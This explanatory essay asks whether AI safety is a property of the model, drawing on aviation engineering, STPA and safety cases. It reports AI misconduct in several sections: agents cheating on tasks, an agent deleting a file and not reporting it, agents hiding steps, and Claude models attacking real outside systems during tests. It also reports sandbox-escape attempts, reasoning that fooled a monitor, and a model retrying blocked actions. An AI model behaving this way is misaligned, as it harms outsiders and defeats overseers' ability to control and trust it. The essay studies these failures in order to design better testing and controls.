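Most of the requirements have a fairly clear subject, although the evidence for one often depends on another:

| Subject | Requirements | Who can check them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The network | Suitable data, correct labels, measured errors, performance on new inputs | Its developer, for the declared conditions |
| The aircraft | Assurance level, camera and computer, monitor and backup, warnings and override | The aircraft manufacturer |
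| The operation | Staying within the domain, crew training, watching for changes in performance | The airline, with information from the manufacturer |

The operational design domain belongs in all three rows. The developer has to test the network across it, the manufacturer has to give the crew or the monitor a way to detect its edge, and the airline has to choose routes and weather limits that keep flights inside it. A developer that writes down the conditions can therefore finish a large part of the work without knowing the customer, much as the supplier of an electric motor can.

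The airline's part is easy to neglect because it may change while the equipment stays the same. An airline that adds a foggy airport to its timetable, for example, needs to know whether fog is inside the domain and how often the aid will be wrong there. It can estimate this frequency from its own weather records if the manufacturer supplies an error rate for each range of visibility, not just a single average.

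## Is the safety of a general-purpose AI model a property of the model?

The developer of a runway-finding network can list the conditions in which it should work, and an airline can compare them with its own routes. Nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose AI model, because customers use the same model to answer medical questions, write software and deal with email, often through products the developer has never seen. AI companies and regulators still put much of their effort into testing models before release, as if the results would hold wherever the model was used.

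The model is only the trained network, while the AI system also includes tools, safeguards, operators and users. Many AI systems are now agents, in which the model chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as running commands on a computer, to complete a task.

### An email that might be phishing

In March 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor challenged the assumption behind this testing in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay on the site AI as Normal Technology. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link. The email might say that a project deadline is close and ask the recipient to click, and an honest colleague could send the same text. The harm is in the web page behind the link, which the criminal doesn't have to show to the model. A model could therefore avoid writing phishing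 emails only by refusing to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences belong where the attack arrives, in email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses.

They make the same argument about disinformation. Even a model that never wrote anything false could accurately summarise real news stories for someone who then added a misleading context. They cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false posts did.

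They allow a few exceptions for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children and copyrighted text that a model has memorised. They first included intimate images made without consent, then withdrew the example when a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person consented. A developer can still block all nude images, because that hinders legitimate users only a little, whereas blocking all emails would hinder them a great deal.

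Narayanan and Kapoor apply the argument mainly to misuse and think it is weaker for accidents and for models that cheat on their tasks. They still see a use for model testing. They want red teams, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, to focus on what new things it lets attackers do, so that defenders elsewhere get a warning.

The phishing example depends on the model having information about only a small part of the crime, as was usual in 2024. If a criminal now asks an agent to run the whole campaign, including the page that collects the passwords, the agent has most of the context it needs to refuse. The criminal can hide the purpose again by splitting the work between several accounts, though this takes time and effort. How much information a model has about its use therefore depends on how someone deploys it. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's general view but weakens their claim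 that nobody can delegate such decisions to a model.

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, because O'Keefe is discussing where to put a safeguard, while Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly discussing whether anyone can judge safety without knowing the use. A developer can build a safeguard into a model without thinking that the safeguard alone makes every use of the model safe.

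### Upstream and downstream

McDermid and colleagues describe the same division as one between two professions. Upstream safety is the assessment of a general model's capabilities, usually by its developer. Downstream safety is traditional safety engineering, which assesses a product in the setting where people will use it. Upstream work covers harms beyond physical injury, such as political manipulation, and has to keep pace with models that developers update quickly and users can adapt.

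McDermid and colleagues described Google DeepMind's framework in 2025 as setting levels of capability in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research at which a model might need extra safeguards. They point out that these capabilities are not hazards, and compare them to the "particular risks" that aircraft engineers study, such as an engine that breaks apart and cuts power, fuel and hydraulic lines. A model's ability to act autonomously could similarly contribute to many kinds of harm, or it could be used harmlessly, for example to produce pictures of cats.

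The comparison suggests that the two professions could share the work, as suppliers and aircraft manufacturers do. A model's developer can measure what the model can do and how it tends to behave, and a hospital or bank can work out what that would mean for its patients or accounts. To do this, the hospital or bank needs the developer's detailed results, not just a statement that the model passed its tests.

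*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) puts more weight on organisations. (AUC is a common measure of how well a model sorts cases into categories.) The paper treats a model's scores for alignment, bias or robustness as facts about a component, which are necessary for safety but don't establish it. In one example, the 737 MAX, Boeing argued to regulators that MCAS had already worked well on a military tanker, although the airliner's version differed in ways that pilots didn't know about. Another example is a healthcare model that used patients' past costs to estimate how ill they were. Black patients in the United States had received less care for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried about bias, but predicting costs more accurately would not have removed it.

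Kroll and colleagues trace such failures to constant rush, weak internal controls, and cultures where nobody wants to hear bad news. They also reject the idea of risk "from AI" because they think it distracts from how risks arise in particular systems. That goes too far for agents, because a failure can have causes in both the organisation and the model. A company's decisions about training, for example, can change how its model behaves for every customer.

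### Why the model still needs its own assessment

Putting different models in the same situation can help show whether behaviour comes from the model. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, known as reward hacking, and covers 20 models in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 62.8% for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

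A company could therefore swap one model for another, leave the rest of its product alone and get very different behaviour. Buying the most capable model may not help. The UK's AI Security Institute found no relation between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat, according to CyberScoop, and the institute's researchers suspect that training techniques are responsible.

An experiment by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, supports this suspicion. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude on 80 sets of tasks that rewarded cheating. In a simulated security exercise that it could not complete honestly, this version attacked an outside company in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models did. The attack was simulated, but the result is good evidence that a disposition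 learned in one setting can appear in another. Cawley (2026) reports the same argument about Gray Swan's results in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*.

Agents also take actions that their operators never specified. In a Gray Swan scenario described by Faisal, an agent had to free space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report this. The person who set the task hadn't chosen that file and may not have known it existed. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about missing context applies in reverse here, because the agent had more information about the situation than its operator did. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the independent evaluator METR, lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent exceeded its task and took steps to hide something.

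The case for assessing the model is strongest when its developer releases the weights, because anyone can then run a copy without the developer's filters, monitoring or account bans. *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) lists three places where developers can limit what a model can do: the training data, the weights, and the guardrails around the deployed model. Only the limits made through the data and weights remain in a downloaded copy.

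Even safety changes that remain in the weights when someone downloads them may achieve little. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a developer removes cyberattack material from the training data, and the model scores 80% on a hacking test instead of 90%. If its predecessor scored 30%, the removal has prevented only a sixth of the improvement, and anyone who downloads the weights still gets a model much better at hacking than the last one.

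### What the scores leave out

A hacking score doesn't show who is using the model, which tools they have connected to it, or how well their targets are protected. Even if the developer has removed cyberattack material from the training data, a user could let the model look that material up or train a downloaded copy on it. Removing it might also make the model less useful to people who test their own systems for weaknesses.

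Hacking scores can be misleading, because models cheat on those tests too. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study by the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the exercises but solved only 26.1% without cheating.

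Gray Swan's cheating rate is an average that gives each scenario the same weight. Suppose a model never cheats in 24 of the 25 scenarios and cheats in 20% of runs in the other. Its average is 0.8%, the same as the best result. A company that used the model only for tasks like those in the last scenario would see cheating 25 times as often as that average. Even at 0.8%, a company that ran 10,000 such tasks a day would have about 80 cases of cheating a day, and the score doesn't show whether each would result in a deleted file or a fraudulent payment.

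An operator's instructions can change how often a model cheats. In Kouremetis's study, the strictest warnings reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and four cheated more under a stricter prompt. An operator therefore has to test its own instructions on the model it plans to use.

Other agents can have an even larger effect. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Most copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Tests of single agents would reveal little of this risk, although a developer could also test how readily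 an agent copies cheating.

Some safety scores measure more than the model itself. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, and it separates refusals by the model from refusals by the online service customers use to access it. The distinction matters to anyone who plans to run the model elsewhere, because the service's refusals would no longer apply.

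### Safety tests that reached real systems

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained access to outside organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In each exercise, a model had to find a piece of information hidden on a fictional company's network. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. The usual safeguards against hacking were off because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do.

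Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) called the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model through a test. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos also drew lessons about containment from the incidents. On this view, the models did what the testers had asked and reasonably treated everything they found as part of the exercise.

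Anthropic changed its view in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It still blamed the open connection, but also identified two faults in the models: they interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on (biased reasoning), and they pursued the task recklessly.

The evidence is strongest for Claude Mythos 5, which had repeatedly stated in its written reasoning that it was in a simulation. Researchers restarted the model from points in the original record after editing what it could see. When they made the internet look more real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. They also showed separate copies of the model the same computer outputs one at a time, without the earlier history. Those copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system,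 so the signs were not simply too obscure for the model to read.

The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, partly because it shared a name with the fictional company. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An unreleased research model eventually concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic had cited this in July as grounds for cautious optimism, but when researchers reran the model from earlier points in the run, it usually continued the attack.

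A separate British test makes it harder to attribute everything to the open connection. The AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unauthorised actions. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents using OpenAI's models also did this.

Anthropic also built simulations of the situations to compare its models. The middle column below shows how often each model took at least one severely harmful action in a rebuilt version of the exercise. The last column shows how often each model tried to get out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, during ordinary programming work.

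| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The models faced the same scenarios, so the differences are evidence of different dispositions. But no single number describes a model, since Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox yet did something severely harmful in a third of the rebuilt exercises. The rates in the middle column probably overstate how often the models would behave badly in ordinary use, because the software running the exercise tried to provoke bad behaviour. The models were also right, in this case, to conclude that nothing was real.

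The rates also depend on how often such a situation arises, which Anthropic does not know. Its July review found an intrusion in six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. Those runs involved several models and many tests, so the figure can't be compared directly with the 82% for Mythos 5, but it does show how much a rate can change when testers select the conditions most likely to cause trouble.

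An organisational decision of the kind that Kroll and colleagues emphasise partly explains Mythos 5's behaviour. Anthropic had trained two versions, only one of them on impossible tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure. The version without this training scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, a version with more of the impossible-task training averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

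### Constraints for the testers and for the agent

STPA, the hazard analysis method from Leveson's work, is useful here because it can treat the testers and the agent as two controllers. The loss is harm to people outside the test, and the hazard is an agent acting on a system whose owner has not agreed to take part. Both controllers were using a wrong picture of the situation. The testers thought that the network was closed, and the agent's reasoning treated what it found there as simulated. A short analysis might produce these constraints:

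| Controller | Unsafe action | Safety constraint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testers | Start a run while the internet is reachable | Verify the isolation before every evaluation |
| Testers | Set a task that has no permitted solution | Confirm that the task is solvable within its limits |
| Testers | Describe the network without setting limits | State which systems the agent may use, as an instruction |
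| Testers | Let a run continue after the agent exceeds its limits | Monitor the run live and stop it |
| Agent | Act against a system that may be real and outside the exercise | Treat the system as real and off limits until someone authorises the action |
| Agent | Continue after finding evidence that the system is real | Stop and tell a person |

Anthropic asked its testing partners to adopt the four constraints on testers in August. The runs had lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so someone monitoring them live would have had plenty of time to intervene.

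The last step of STPA, in which analysts ask how a constraint could fail, adds a further requirement that the agent have a way to stop its task. An instruction to stop is useless without one, and only the testers can provide it. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

Testers can check directly whether a network is connected, but they have to infer a model's disposition from a sample of runs. If an agent behaved well in 150 runs of the rebuilt exercise, it could still take a harmful action in up to 2% of runs, by the arithmetic used for failure-free flying hours. Sealing the network would protect outsiders from all the models in the table, whatever their dispositions, so it is the better first precaution for a test that doesn't need the internet. But sealing offers no protection once a customer gives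 the agent internet access to do its job.

A monitor is a third controller, and it can share the agent's mistakes. Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. This is a common-cause failure like those that defeat redundant aircraft systems. But the reasoning can also help, since the same monitor would probably have missed the research model's intrusion if that model had not written down the harm it had noticed. Two monitors, one with the reasoning and one without, would cover both cases.

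Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, one of its public products, would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on defences outside the model, at least for customers who can't switch those defences off.

### What STPA has found at AI developers

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied a hypothetical developer that lets an AI agent write code for its internal systems. They based the developer on public documents from real companies and analysed it using STPA, STECA (a related method for early-stage analysis) and Hollnagel's FRAM.

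STECA, a method for finding gaps in a plan before the system is built, produced about 50 findings. The documents didn't name anyone responsible for four important actions, including the decision to pause or restrict a model. They named someone who could temporarily expand a deployment before an audit, but nobody with the matching power to shrink it. They also mentioned a 30-minute monitoring delay, which may be too long for an agent that can change a lot of code in that time.

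Carlucci and colleagues used STPA to identify a hazard in which the safeguards no longer match the capabilities of the model they are supposed to contain. They also found, using FRAM, that small variations in everyday work could gradually make safeguards less independent of one another. Tests of the model alone would not reveal either problem.

These findings concern what companies have published, and a real company may have filled the gaps privately. Carlucci and colleagues also acknowledge that other analysts would probably draw the system differently. This choice matters because they drew the boundary around the developer's organisation, while the Claude incidents happened in an outside partner's test environment. Anthropic had made a similar omission that spring by concentrating its security work on its internal systems. It later said the work had missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations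 above all".

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) turns STPA into prompts that help engineers find ways people could lose control of an AI system. The paper applies them to an imaginary intelligence agency that uses agents to monitor chats. The framework covers one simple control loop. It does not yet deal fully with several agents working together or with AI that modifies its own training, and it isn't meant to solve alignment. An analyst can use it to find where an agent's bad judgement would be dangerous, but needs to test the model to learn how often its judgement is bad.

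Neither study compared its findings with those of a team using another method. The evidence for STPA on AI is therefore weaker than the evidence from aviation, where some analysts predicted problems that later appeared in service.

### Safety cases for advanced models

Developers have begun to borrow the safety case from older industries. McDermid and colleagues describe three kinds of argument that such a case might use. An inability argument is that the model could not cause the harm in any realistic setting. A control argument is that existing measures would prevent the harm. A trustworthiness argument is that the model could cause the harm but would not.

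Each argument combines claims about the model with claims about its surroundings. A model's abilities depend on its tools, so an inability argument for a chatbot may fail once someone connects the same model to laboratory equipment. A control argument depends on how hard the model tries to get round the controls. When Anthropic reran the Mythos 5 incident with a filter that blocked dangerous actions, the model often tried similar actions again. Even a trustworthiness argument depends on the surroundings, because its evidence comes from particular tests and the model may behave differently in other conditions. Vaid's agents, for example, behaved much worse in company than alone.

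Suppose, for illustration, that an agent attempts something harmful in 1% of tasks and a monitor misses 2% of those attempts. If the two are independent, harm gets through in:

1/100 × 1/50 = 1 in 5,000 tasks

If the reasoning that misleads the agent also misleads the monitor, the monitor might miss half the attempts. Harm would then get through in 1 task in 200, which is 25 times as often. Testing the agent and the monitor on separate sets of examples would not show the difference. For this reason, McDermid and colleagues suggest assessing AI guardrails using the long-established engineering study of common-mode failures.

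A control argument also holds only where the controls are running. Researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning warn that AI companies often use models internally before putting safeguards in place (reported in Gioino, 2026, *We can't trust them completely*). A safety case for the public product would not cover that use, even though the model is the same.

An assessor who wants to judge a particular deployment therefore needs answers from several organisations:

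| Subject | Questions | Who can answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model | What can it do with the best available tools? How often does it cheat, exceed its limits or disregard evidence in each kind of situation? Does it copy other agents? | The developer and independent testers |
| The AI system | Which safeguards were on during the tests, and will they be on in use? Can the same mistake defeat both the model and its monitor? Can the agent stop, and can a person stop it in time? | The company that builds the product |
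| The operation | Which accounts, data and machines can the agent reach? Who authorises its actions? How many tasks will it do, and of what kind? Who will notice if that changes? | The organisation that uses it |

The answers about the operation determine how good the other answers have to be. A company that uses an agent to draft replies for staff to check can accept a cheating rate that would be intolerable if the agent paid invoices by itself. The answers about the model stop being valid when the developer replaces it, even if the product keeps its name. Between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, the rate of attempts to leave the sandbox fell from 59% to zero, and an update could just as easily make a model worse.

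A developer that publishes a model's weights can't answer the questions about the AI system or its operation, because it doesn't know who will run the model or how. It also can't recall the copies if it later finds a problem. So before release, the developer has to assess the model as if someone will run it with no safeguards, connect it to powerful tools and train it further to remove its restraints.
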